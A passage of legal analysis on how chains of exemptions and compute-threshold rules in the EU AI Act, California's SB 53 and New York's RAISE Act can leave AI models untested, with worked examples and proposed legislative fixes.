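These standards would work badly when the parties are unconnected. If a university publishes a model and an unrelated firm later builds on it, the two had no commitment or common plan, publication had value even without the firm, and neither party's essential aim was to avoid testing. A standard that depends on intention or planning therefore can't reach chains that form innocently, although the public may be just as exposed to an untested model.

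### What the AI laws contain

Recital 22 of the EU AI Act mentions preventing "circumvention" only to explain why the Act applies to foreign providers and deployers. Yew and colleagues report that some commentators see such provisions as an attempt to stop developers from avoiding the Act by moving, but argue that similar opportunities remain. A recital also can't create a duty that the articles don't contain.

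The Act's clearest anti-avoidance clause, Article 80, lets authorities fine a provider that classified its system as not high-risk in order to circumvent the high-risk requirements. The Commission can also designate a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk even if its training compute is below the threshold, based on criteria such as its capabilities and number of users. These powers cover particular classifications. No article of the Act requires an authority to look at several exemptions together, the way Article 13 of the Digital Markets Act does for divided services.

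The abuse of rights principle might fill part of this gap, since the Court of Justice treats it as a general principle that applies even when a law doesn't mention it. A court could use it to deny an exemption to a company that had arranged its affairs artificially. But this would probably be a weak deterrent, because if the court followed *Halifax*, the company would have to meet the duties it had avoided but wouldn't be fined for avoiding them, unless a clause such as Article 80 covered its conduct.

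California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have no general anti-avoidance clause either, only the rule that counts affiliates' revenue. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required courts to disregard corporate formalities and hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they had purposely and unreasonably structured themselves to avoid liability and this would frustrate recovery. Under the laws that passed, judges have to rely on ordinary interpretation. A judge in Fuller's tradition might prevent much avoidance that way, but one who stops at the plain meaning of the definitions would not.

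### Uncertainty, discretion and delay

Hart noted that people who want to obey a standard such as due care may learn what it required only when a court finds that they broke it. Large companies can buy legal advice about this risk, but a university is more likely to avoid it by not publishing. *Good Faith and Law Evasion*, an article by the law professor Samuel Buell, finds serious defects in every common response to evasion. Ignoring evasion is a mistake if much of the harmful activity moves to the edge of the rule. Narrow rules that legislators keep updating are expensive and lag behind, and broad standards inevitably cover too much.

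Courts are also slow. Gregory rearranged the shares in 1928 and the Supreme Court ruled in 1935. The dispute over Ford's vans lasted much longer. Tax authorities can tolerate the delay because they can collect the money later, with interest. A ruling seven years after a model's open release would come too late, though it might deter the next developer.

Officials can act faster than courts. At the start of June 2026, for example, President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary framework for government review of advanced models. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) quotes the order's disclaimer that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

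On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent the AI company Anthropic a letter about its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic needed a licence before any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, could receive them. Anthropic disabled both models. Aaj TV's *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026) reports that the government later let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to some "trusted" US organisations, and lifted the controls on 30 June.

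The letter didn't strictly contradict the disclaimer, which limited only what that section of the order authorised. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) suggests the letter most likely relied on a 2018 export control law that lets the department privately tell a company it needs a licence for activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. The department had often used such letters for semiconductor exports to China, but never this broadly.

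An order that disclaimed licensing and an older power to require export licences together produced something close to a licensing system for two models. This is an exemption chain in reverse, because separate powers combined to create a restriction. Katz and Sandroni note that US constitutional law has a rule for a similar worry, that the government may be converting a power it has into one it lacks.

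The government didn't publish the letter or its reasons. Anthropic said the concern was about ways to bypass the models' safeguards, and that the weaknesses were minor and common to other companies' models. Outsiders couldn't judge who was right. An official later told Congress that other agencies hadn't reviewed the controls and didn't need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

The voluntary framework has the same problem. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) reports that officials finished the framework in early August but declined to make it public. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that the campaign group Protect Democracy has sued for information about it. In October, the public still didn't know which models the framework covers, according to *The Many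 Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

People who favour judges can fairly answer that this was executive discretion. A court would have heard both sides, given reasons and allowed an appeal, and its ruling would have guided other companies. But those safeguards also make courts slow. A legislature that wants quick action against an exemption chain will be tempted to give the power to officials, as the Digital Markets Act does with the Commission. It would then need to require published reasons and prompt judicial review.

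### Using a search to decide where standards belong

Checking and standards can work together, because a search can show which vague words matter. A programmer can leave a disputed term open and run the search once for each reading. Four disputed terms with two readings each would need 16 searches, because every combination must be checked. If the result is the same every time, the vagueness doesn't affect the property being checked. If the property holds on one reading of a term and fails on another, the drafters must define the term or give someone the power to decide what it means.

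One repair to the invented statute described earlier counted the training compute in a model's whole lineage, but only for people who sell models. Suppose a company gives away a 115-unit model, built on an open 90-unit one, and earns its money from support contracts. Under a narrow reading of "sell", nobody has to test the model. A broad reading would require the company to test it, but might also cover a hobbyist who accepts donations.

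No definition of "sell" is likely to sort every such case correctly, so a standard is useful here. The drafters could apply the lineage rule to anyone who supplies a model "in the course of business" and let judges work out what that means. They could also copy the design of Rule 152 by exempting individuals who earn less than a fixed amount from a model, and removing the exemption only if someone uses it as part of a plan to evade testing. The fixed amount would let hobbyists know whether they were exempt, and the drafters could use the search to check that this part of the rule protects the intended hobbyists.

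Judges' rulings can also improve later searches, since each one adds a settled case and sometimes a step that nobody had listed. Drafters might learn about some arrangements, such as the company that earns money from support, only from a court.

A search is most useful for finding chains of unrelated parties, which existing doctrines can't reach. When it finds one, the legislature has to either explicitly assign a duty to someone in the chain or accept that the model will go untested.

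## Does a chain of exemptions survive the text of the EU AI Act?

A chain of exemptions usually ends if the model is used to judge people. A company that sells a tool for ranking job applicants will have to meet all of the AI Act's high-risk requirements, whichever exemptions covered the underlying model earlier. Chains last longer if the model goes into a product that isn't high-risk, if it never leaves the company that developed it, or if the product goes on sale before the high-risk rules start to apply.

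The Digital Omnibus, which amends the AI Act, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It changed dozens of provisions but left the exemptions for research, testing, open release, private use and military systems unchanged. It mainly changed the timetable, so high-risk duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for sensitive areas such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The duties on general-purpose models already apply. EUbusiness reports that the Commission's powers to enforce them began on 2 August 2026, though models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

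### What each exemption removes and what ends it

| Provision | What it removes | Condition | What brings duties back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 2(3) | The whole Act, for AI systems | Exclusively military, defence or national security purposes | Any civilian use |
| Article 2(6) | The whole Act, for systems and models | Scientific research is the only purpose | A second purpose |
| Article 2(8) | The whole Act, for research, testing and development work | The work comes before release or first use | Testing in real-world conditions; release or first use |
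| Article 2(12) | The whole Act, for AI systems | A free and open-source licence | The system is high-risk, prohibited or under disclosure duties |
| Articles 3(4) and 2(10) | A deployer's duties | Purely personal, non-professional use | Professional use |
| Article 6(3) | High-risk duties, for a system in a sensitive area | No significant risk, for example because the task is narrow or preparatory | Profiling of people |
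| Article 25 | The first provider's role, when someone else turns its system into a high-risk one | The other party becomes the provider | The first provider must still help, unless it ruled out high-risk use |
| Article 53(2) | Two kinds of documentation, for general-purpose models | An open licence, with weights, architecture and usage information public | Systemic risk |

Article 2(12) covers systems, Article 53(2) covers models, Article 2(8) covers an activity, and Article 2(10) covers a person. An exemption therefore doesn't carry over automatically when a developer turns a model into a product, because each new form has to qualify again.

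Providers decide for themselves whether the Article 6(3) exemption applies, and the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems interpret it strictly. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that the exemption could be "narrower than many providers anticipate". According to Arthur Cox, the draft also covers connected AI systems whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. This would help against a company that splits one risky product into several harmless-looking parts, but not against exemptions that apply one after another.

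The Omnibus also made it harder for outsiders to check how providers use Article 6(3). A provider that relies on it must still register the system in the public database, but the entry no longer includes a short summary of the provider's reasons.

### From a university model to a job applicant

Suppose a European university trains a language model to study bias in hiring. Training takes just over 10²³ operations, the figure the Commission's guidelines use as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose. That is far below the 10²⁵ operations at which the law presumes systemic risk.

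While the team trains the model and experiments on it in the laboratory, the exemptions for scientific research and for work before release both apply. Nobody has any obligations under the Act at this stage, though data protection law still applies.

The team builds the model into a program that ranks CVs and tests it on CVs sent in by volunteers. The exemption for work before release doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act describes as temporary testing outside a laboratory or simulated environment. Under Article 60, anyone testing a high-risk system this way must submit a plan to the national authority for approval, register the test and obtain the volunteers' informed consent. The test can last six months and be extended once by up to six more, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the program's decisions.

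The scientific research exemption in Article 2(6) has no exception for real-world testing, unlike the exemption for pre-release work in Article 2(8). A team that qualifies under Article 2(6) doesn't need Article 2(8), so it can argue that Article 60, which governs real-world testing, never applies to it. Article 60 also addresses "providers or prospective providers", which hardly describes researchers with no plans for a product. Recital 25 does preserve the rules on real-world testing, but in a sentence about the pre-release exemption.

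If the team has already discussed selling the program, research is no longer its only purpose and Article 60 applies. Otherwise, the team may need only the consent and ethical approval that other rules require. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny*, a summary of the paper by Meszaros and colleagues, calls the distinctions behind both exemptions "increasingly difficult to sustain". Legislators could settle whether Article 60 covers research-only programs by adding the real-world testing exception to Article 2(6) as well.

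**Open release.** The university uploads the model's weights to a public repository under an open licence. The Commission's guidelines list such an upload as an example of placing a general-purpose model on the market. But the Act's definition also requires a commercial activity, and a university's upload may or may not count as one, depending on the case. If it does, and the research exemption has ended, the university must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

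The AI Act doesn't require providers of general-purpose models below the level of systemic risk to test those models for dangers, whether open or closed.

A firm with three employees downloads the model, trains it further on old job applications and sells the result as a tool that ranks candidates. The Act lists filtering job applications among its high-risk uses, so the firm is now the provider of a high-risk system. The open-source exemption doesn't cover high-risk systems. The firm can't use the exemption in Article 6(3) either, because predicting how well someone will do a job is profiling.

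The firm's size makes little difference. The Omnibus lets small companies use a simplified documentation form and a simpler quality management system, but they still have to manage risks, test the product and show that it complies. Providers of recruitment tools assess compliance themselves, without an outside body.

The chain of exemptions breaks at this point, but the firm may not be able to do what the law requires, because it has to understand the model's weaknesses and the data behind them, and the university has most of that information. Hacker and colleagues complained in 2025 that such a firm had no real claim on the model's provider, and the Omnibus partly addresses this problem. Article 25(4) requires the maker of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its suppliers on the help it needs. It now expressly covers suppliers of AI models, and breaching it can lead to a fine. The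 exception for open-source suppliers doesn't extend to general-purpose models.

Read literally, this means the university needs a written agreement with every firm that builds a high-risk product on its model. But anyone can download an open model without asking, so the university doesn't know who those firms are. By the time one of them gets in touch, the research grant may have run out and the team may have left.

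The firm is worse off if the university still has its research exemption, because then the Act doesn't apply to the university at all. The firm is also worse off if the model is too narrow to be general-purpose, because the open-source exception then releases the university from the agreement. The firm's own duties are the same in every case.

A different rule applies to a firm that turns a complete AI system, such as a general chatbot, into a recruitment tool. Under the amended Article 25(2), the chatbot's provider must give the firm documentation, explain the system's known limitations and the ways it fails, and allow access for testing. If the provider has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one, it owes none of this, and the firm must meet all the duties for the high-risk system without a right to that help.

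An employer that buys the tool is a deployer. It must follow the instructions, have a trained person oversee the tool, keep its logs for at least six months, report serious incidents, and tell staff and applicants that it is using the tool. If the employer instead downloads the university's model and builds its own ranking tool, it becomes a provider and has the same duties as the firm.

**Use by a private person.** A job seeker who runs their own CV through the tool at home has no duties under the Act. The same is probably true of a parent who uses it to choose a babysitter, although the parent is using it to assess someone else. The firm still has its duties as provider in both cases.

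The private-use exemption may also be too narrow, because it covers only the duties of deployers. Under Article 25, any "third-party" who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk counts as its provider. Read literally, this could give the parent a provider's duties for asking an ordinary chatbot to rank the babysitters. No authority is likely to pursue this, and a court could hold that a user can't change the intended purpose, because the Act defines it by what the provider intended. A search for overreach like the one on the invented statute would still flag the case.

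| Step | Who owes what | Does the chain hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory research | University: nothing | Yes, as legislators intended |
| Test with volunteers | University: approval, registration and consent under Article 60, unless research is its only purpose | Disputed |
| Open release | University: copyright policy and training summary, if the release is commercial and the research exemption has ended | Yes, in that nobody has to test the model |
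| Adaptation and sale | Firm: all high-risk duties. University: a written agreement with the firm, if the Act applies to it | No, but the firm may lack information it needs |
| Use in hiring | Employer: oversight, logs, notice and incident reports | No |
| Use at home | Private person: nothing. Firm: its duties as provider | Only for the user |

The duties in the last three rows begin on 2 December 2027.

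### What "sole purpose" means after publication

An open licence lets anyone use a model for anything, including commercial products. There are two main readings of how this affects a research exemption that depends on a "sole purpose".

The research exemption ends at publication. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, cites an early paper by Hacker and colleagues for the view that a public release probably never has research as its only purpose. Recital 25 supports this view, since it exempts systems developed solely for research but provides that any other AI system used for research "should remain subject to" the Act (text from artificialintelligenceact.eu). The EU's Court of Justice also generally interprets exceptions narrowly.

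On the second reading, the exemption depends on why the researchers built the model, and a stranger's later use can't change that. Article 2(8) ends its exemption at placing on the market, whereas Article 2(6) doesn't mention placing on the market, and the legislators may have intended the difference. *Recital 25*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also calls for respect for freedom of science, which includes publishing. Recital 109 goes further and excuses people who "develop or use" general-purpose models for scientific research.

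Pistillo rejects the argument from Recital 109. The article requires that a model be both developed and put into service for research, so the recital's "or" would widen the exemption, and he cites seven judgments to show that a recital can't override an article. But the article's own wording is a problem, because the Act defines "putting into service" only for AI systems, as supplying a system for its first use. Under a literal reading, a model by itself could never meet the condition, although the article is clearly meant to exempt models.

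A research-only licence would strengthen the university's claim to a single purpose, but Article 53(2) requires a licence that lets people use, modify and distribute the model, and the Commission's guidelines don't accept research-only licences as open. If the research exemption then failed, the university would owe all four documents required for general-purpose models instead of two. An ordinary open licence would keep the number at two but weaken the research claim. The two exemptions are therefore harder to combine in the way Castro feared.

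The Act also leaves unclear what counts as scientific research. Recital 25 distinguishes it from "product-oriented" research, but the Act defines neither. To interpret the terms, Pistillo turns to REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which makes a similar distinction. Under REACH, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research covers product development and can run at full production scale.

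For AI, this comparison suggests asking about the scale and purpose of the work. Training a small model to misbehave to study the misbehaviour would be scientific, while finding ways to use computer chips more efficiently would be product-oriented. Pistillo admits that the comparison has limits. The Large Hadron Collider is plainly science despite its huge scale, and a general discovery about how models learn may end up in the next product.

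By contrast, a recital in EU data protection law interprets scientific research broadly, to include applied and privately funded work. A university project with a company partner might therefore count as scientific research under data protection law but as product-oriented under the approach in REACH.

*What Counts as Scientific Research?* (Wyber, 2026) reports that in November 2025 the Commission proposed a formal definition of scientific research for the EU's data protection law, which could become a reference point for other EU laws. According to the paper, REACH, which covers chemicals, is the only EU law that currently defines research in its binding provisions. A broad definition would help universities that work with companies, but if courts adopted it for the AI Act, companies could also claim that Act's research exemption more easily.

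The first reading is stronger for a model under an ordinary open licence, because the university has deliberately allowed commercial use. No court has decided the question. Legislators could settle it by stating in Article 2(6) that the exemption ends when someone places the model on the market. To meet Wernick and Meding's objections, they would also need to protect researchers who publish a model with a paper.

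How much this matters depends on what the researchers publish. The dispute is over whether two documents are required if they publish a general-purpose model without systemic risk, and over whether the full high-risk duties apply if they publish a working CV-ranking program. A narrow model published without a user interface is subject to no duties under the Act on either reading, because the Act regulates AI systems and general-purpose models, and such a model is neither.

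### Use inside the developer's own company

A developer can use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it to the public. Safety researchers worry most about developers using internal models to build the next generation, because mistakes or hidden faults could carry over into systems that people understand less and less. Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, sets out the arguments on whether the Act covers internal use.

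The Act's text suggests that it covers AI systems a company builds for its own use. It applies to providers that put a system into service, which it defines to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union", so an employer that builds its own recruitment tool is a provider. The Act also applies to deployers located in the EU, a term broad enough to include a company's own European staff. If a company runs the system abroad and its European staff use the results, the rule on output used in the EU may also apply.

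General-purpose models are a harder case, because the Act covers their providers only when they place a model on the market. The definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before that point. A company can therefore argue that a model it has never offered to anyone isn't covered.

Pistillo gives three answers, the first of which is that "placing on the market" might include internal use. The term requires a commercial activity, which an EU law on deforestation defines to include use in a company's own business. The Commission's guidelines also list a model's use for "internal processes" as an example of market placement. Pistillo concedes that this reading stretches the term's ordinary meaning and would erase most of the difference between placing on the market and putting into service.

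His second answer is better. Under Recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into the provider's own system and puts that system into service. A model usually has to be part of a system to do useful work, because it needs software, computing power and access to files. Google DeepMind's coding agent AlphaEvolve, for example, is a system built on Gemini models, and the company has used it to improve its data centres, its chip design and the training of Gemini itself. On this reading, putting a similar agent into service in the EU would bring its models under the Act, even if nobody outside the company used it.

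Third, he argues that leaving these models out would clash with the purpose of the Act's scope rules and distort enforcement. The Act would then apply to in-house systems built on narrower models but not to those built on general-purpose models, which are usually more capable and can pose greater risks. He acknowledges that this result might still fit the Act, because it places lighter duties on general-purpose models than on AI systems.

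An exception in Recital 97 weakens the argument drawn from that recital, and Pistillo mentions the exception only in a footnote. The duties on models don't apply if a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others, and the use doesn't affect people's rights. A model that takes minutes at meetings would probably qualify, but one that screens the company's job applicants would not, because it affects their rights.

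AI research falls in between. A model's work looks essential to a product if it designs and trains the next commercial model, but if it only speeds up work that engineers could do anyway, the company could argue that it isn't essential. That argument will become less convincing as models take over more of the research.

Both sides also rely heavily on a recital. Pistillo cites a Court of Justice case to show that a recital can help interpret a rule, but the court added in the same passage that a recital can't itself be a rule. This weakens his argument that internal use counts as market placement and a company's claim to the exception for internal processes equally, since neither appears in the articles.

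The research exemptions probably don't help a company that uses AI to develop its products. Article 2(6) covers only scientific research, and designing the next commercial model is product-oriented. Pistillo reads Article 2(8) as covering research *on* a model before its first use, but not research *with* it afterwards. A company might reply that it is still testing the model while its engineers work with it, and the Act doesn't say exactly when testing ends and use begins.

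If the company later releases a model with systemic risk, some duties also cover the time before release, because the company must assess and reduce risks over the model's whole life, including during development. The Commission-backed code of practice for general-purpose models lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. Under the code, companies should also describe how they have used a model to develop others. The gap is therefore widest for a model that the company never releases, because these duties never take effect.

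The Commission may soon have to decide whether the Act covers models that a company has not released. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. At a meeting on 16 November, the AI Office briefed the Act's advisory forum on incidents and on the automation of AI research. The Commission would need to decide the question if any of the incidents involved an unreleased model.

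California's SB 53 avoids much of this argument by explicitly requiring large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use of their frontier models. The EU could similarly make the Act apply when a provider puts a general-purpose model into service, as well as when it places one on the market. To avoid regulating every in-house experiment, it could limit this change to models with systemic risk.

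### Routes that stay open however courts rule

The Act already closes several routes to unregulated deployment. An open licence doesn't exempt a high-risk system, a provider can't classify a tool as harmless if it ranks people, and a military system loses its exemption when someone puts it to civilian use. Courts or the Commission could close other routes through interpretation, including keeping a system's research status after publication and using general-purpose models internally, but some gaps would remain.

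**Products sold before the deadline.** Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to a high-risk system placed on the market before the new rules begin only if its design later changes significantly. According to recital 39, placing one copy on the market before then is enough to exempt later copies of the same design. If the firm lawfully sells its first copy of the ranking tool in November 2027, it can keep selling that design without meeting the high-risk duties. Private employers that use the tool would also be exempt from those duties.

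Data protection law and bans on discrimination would still protect applicants. The firm would also lose this exemption if it changed the design significantly, and AI products tend to change often. But a basic tool that works well enough could stay on sale for years. The same article sets a deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. Extending that deadline to private companies would close the gap.

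Suppose the firm uses the university's model for a product that isn't high-risk, such as a chatbot that gives relationship advice. The firm must tell users that they are talking to an AI, but neither it nor the university has to test how the model responds to someone in distress. This was probably deliberate, because the legislators decided which areas were sensitive and left the rest lightly regulated. The Commission can add high-risk uses without a new law only in areas already on the high-risk list. Relationship advice isn't one of those areas, so the Commission could only propose a new law to add it.

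The firm and the university could arrange their written agreement more easily if the university offered standard terms to everyone who downloads the model. The Act allows the AI Office to draft voluntary standard terms for contracts between providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers. The Office could write a version for open models, under which the university would publish a fixed set of information on the training data, known weaknesses and test results, and a firm would accept the terms by downloading the model. Authorities would have to agree that this satisfies Article 25(4).

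Standard terms wouldn't bind a university that is still exempt, or help a firm whose supplier has ruled out high-risk use. In those cases the firm would have to find the model's weaknesses itself or build on a different one. Legislators could instead require anyone who publishes a model or system to include basic information about its known limitations, even if they are otherwise exempt. That would put a new duty on the researchers whom Wernick and Meding want to protect, though a much lighter one than the high-risk rules.

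## Do compute thresholds hold when models are built from other models?

Compute thresholds work best when one company trains a model from scratch and releases it itself, and less well when a developer starts from someone else's model. The EU's method adds up the earlier training, so a model can cross the threshold after passing through several firms. But a separate rule assigns responsibility based on each firm's contribution alone. Several modest contributions can therefore produce a model above the threshold without any firm being clearly bound by the legal duties.

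### Why laws count operations

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain the choice of training compute. It combines the size of a model and the amount of training data into one number, which a developer can estimate fairly easily. For many large language models the estimate is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens of training data therefore took about 7.5 × 10²² operations. The developer chooses both numbers before training starts, which is why it can make the estimate in advance.

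The connection to danger is less direct. It relies on *scaling laws*, the regular relationships between the compute used in training and the model's performance. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) calls the thresholds "simple and clean, albeit imprecise". A scaling law describes a particular way of training, so a developer who finds a more efficient one can build an equally capable model with a lower compute count.

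### What the EU counts, and who has to answer for it

The AI Act's test for systemic risk is whether a model's capabilities "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The threshold of 10²⁵ operations only creates a presumption that a model passes this test. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that its model will reach it. The provider can argue that its model is an exception and lacks these capabilities, but the Commission won't accept safeguards as a reason, because it regards them as a way of managing the risk.

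The Commission can now enforce these duties. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

The Commission's guidelines also say what developers should count towards the total. It includes the original training run, any fine-tuning, and the compute spent generating private synthetic data, even samples that were thrown away. If developers merge existing models or start from one, they should count the compute used to train those models too. They can leave out safety testing, failed experiments and synthetic data that anyone can access. They can also leave out the training of a "parent" model whose outputs they used to teach a smaller one. An estimate is acceptable if the developer believes it is accurate to within 30%.

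Separate rules determine who counts as a model's provider. If the original provider, or a contractor working on its behalf, develops a model further after the main training run, the result is still the same model. When an unrelated firm modifies the model, the Commission treats that firm as a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough guide, this means the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. The law firm Orrick, in *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), stresses that this test applies only to downstream firms, not to the original provider.

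A firm that passes the one-third mark must provide documents only about its modification. But if the original model already had systemic risk, the new model is presumed to have it too, and the firm must meet the full set of safety duties. The Commission chose a relative threshold because adding the same amount of data takes more compute on a large model than on a small one. It justifies the one-third figure with an expectation, not a measurement, of how much a model will change, and it acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications might reach the threshold.

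About 20 models appeared to exceed the 10²⁵ threshold at the end of 2024, according to Pistillo and Villalobos. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that, as of April 2026, tens more were expected to pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission hadn't committed to one. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. Raising it would free developers from obligations for models that are no longer near the frontier, but would also let a chain of modifications use more compute without crossing it.

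### California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's. In both laws the threshold is part of the definition of a frontier model, whereas exceeding the EU's creates a presumption that a developer can rebut.

Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* notes that California counts the compute used for fine-tuning. SB 53 adds the compute for the original training run to the compute for any later modifications the developer makes to an earlier model. But it defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, enough compute on it to meet the threshold.

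Suppose a company downloads an open model that took 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train and adds 3 × 10²⁵ of its own. The total is 1.2 × 10²⁶, so the result looks like a frontier model. But on a literal reading, the company isn't a frontier developer, because its own share is less than a third of the threshold. The original developer isn't one either, since it stopped at 9 × 10²⁵. A court might read the definition more broadly, but the legislature could remove the doubt by stating that compute inherited from an earlier model counts towards the developer's total.

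California's $500 million revenue limit affects only the heavier duties, and the state has no separate exemption for academic research. A university that trained a frontier model would have to publish a transparency report when it deployed the model, though lending it for evaluation wouldn't count as deployment.

New York reached the same position by removing distilled models from its RAISE Act. JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety* describes the first version, which applied to "large developers" that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. It covered distilled models if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. The amended version also replaced the spending test with California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster.

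New York still exempts universities engaged in academic research. Companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models don't count as frontier developers there, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). That exclusion makes sense for a firm that puts a chat window on someone else's model, but it's less clear how it applies to a firm that retrains the model.

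Federal law had not displaced either statute by late September 2026. President Trump issued an executive order aimed at limiting state AI regulation shortly before New York's governor signed the first version of the RAISE Act, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. But an executive order can't repeal a state law.

Congress could override both laws, and members of each chamber have drafted bills that would. A bipartisan House draft from June would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that it would also stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that the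 plan does too little about the dangers of advanced AI. A Senate draft would go further by letting the federal government block unsafe models, and would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that neither draft looked likely to pass before the November elections.

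A federal law would still have to specify which developers count as large, and whether they include firms that build on another firm's model.

### Four ways to gain capability without the count

Pistillo and Villalobos examined four techniques that can make a model more capable without a matching increase in counted compute. All four are ordinary engineering practices, which developers use mostly to save money. When they wrote, the main US threshold was in President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so the paper's US proposals are now relevant only as suggestions for other laws.

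**Fine-tuning** is further training of a finished model, usually on a small, specialised dataset. It typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute. Counting all fine-tuning would be impractical, since the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models at the end of 2024. Pistillo and Villalobos therefore looked for the smallest amount of extra training that reliably improves a model's general performance.

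They used a published scaling law in which a model's error at predicting text is proportional to C^(−0.15), where C is training compute. They estimated the random variation in that error at about 1%, so they treated a 2% fall as the smallest convincing improvement. This takes 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times the compute, or 14.4% more. They rounded this up to 15% and proposed counting fine-tuning whenever it exceeds that share of the original training compute, whether in one step or several.

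The derivation is clear, but the 15% figure marks a statistically detectable improvement, which may not make a model dangerous. It could also miss improvements that use less compute. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite a method that greatly improved performance on some tasks with between 0.1% and 1% of the original compute.

**Reuse** means using a finished model, the "teacher", to train a new one. Distillation is one form of it. Two related techniques come from reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error. In both, an experienced program helps train a new one, which may end up better than its teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reuse can cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by up to about a factor of ten.

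It would be easy to take that figure too literally. 

Some of the evidence for it shows only that the student was smaller than its teacher, not that it was equally capable. The tenfold savings for the other two techniques come from reinforcement learning experiments, not from large language models. For language models, Pistillo and Villalobos themselves plot a comparison in which the best distilled models match ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold saving.

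They suggest that a law could either cover every distilled model whose teacher was above the threshold or divide the threshold by ten whenever a developer reuses a model. The first remedy would also apply when a developer trains a very large model, never releases it, and sells only a smaller one distilled from it. But regulators would have to find out that the unreleased teacher exists.

**Expansion** adds new, untrained parameters to a finished model, then trains the larger model. Because part of it already works, it learns faster than a model trained from scratch. In published experiments, this saved between 20% and 76% of the training compute. At 76%, a model that would have needed 10²⁵ operations from scratch needs only 2.4 × 10²⁴. Pistillo and Villalobos therefore suggest an EU threshold of 5 × 10²⁴ for expanded models, or 2 × 10²⁴ for a cautious regulator.

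**More computation at run time** lets a finished model do more work on each request, such as producing many answers and choosing the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 100 to 1,000 times more computation per request can replace about 100 times more training. In mathematics and coding, 100,000 to a million times more computation per request can replace 1,000 to 10,000 times more training.

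One proposal would convert the extra run-time computation into its training equivalent and add it to the total. A model that took 10²⁴ operations to train, and that a developer runs with 1,000 times the usual computation per request, would count as a 10²⁶ model. Its proponents concede that heavy use at this level is expensive, which limits the appeal. The developer of an open model also can't know the run-time figure when it publishes the model, because anyone who downloads it can decide how much computation to spend on each request.

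| Technique | Estimate | Proposed remedy | EU guidelines since July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | General improvement detectable from about 15% more compute | Count it above 15% | It counts |
| Reuse | Saves up to about tenfold | Cover students of large teachers, or cut the threshold tenfold | The teacher's training doesn't count, but generating private training data does |
| Expansion | Saves 20–76% | Lower the threshold to between 2 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ | The smaller model's training counts, but there is no adjustment for the saving |
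| Run-time computation | 100 to 1,000 times more per request replaces about 100 times more training | Add the training equivalent | It doesn't count |

The Commission's guidelines appeared after the paper and settled part of the argument. A developer in the EU that fine-tunes or expands a model can no longer claim that the original training compute doesn't count toward the total. For distillation, however, the Commission left out the compute used to train the teacher model.

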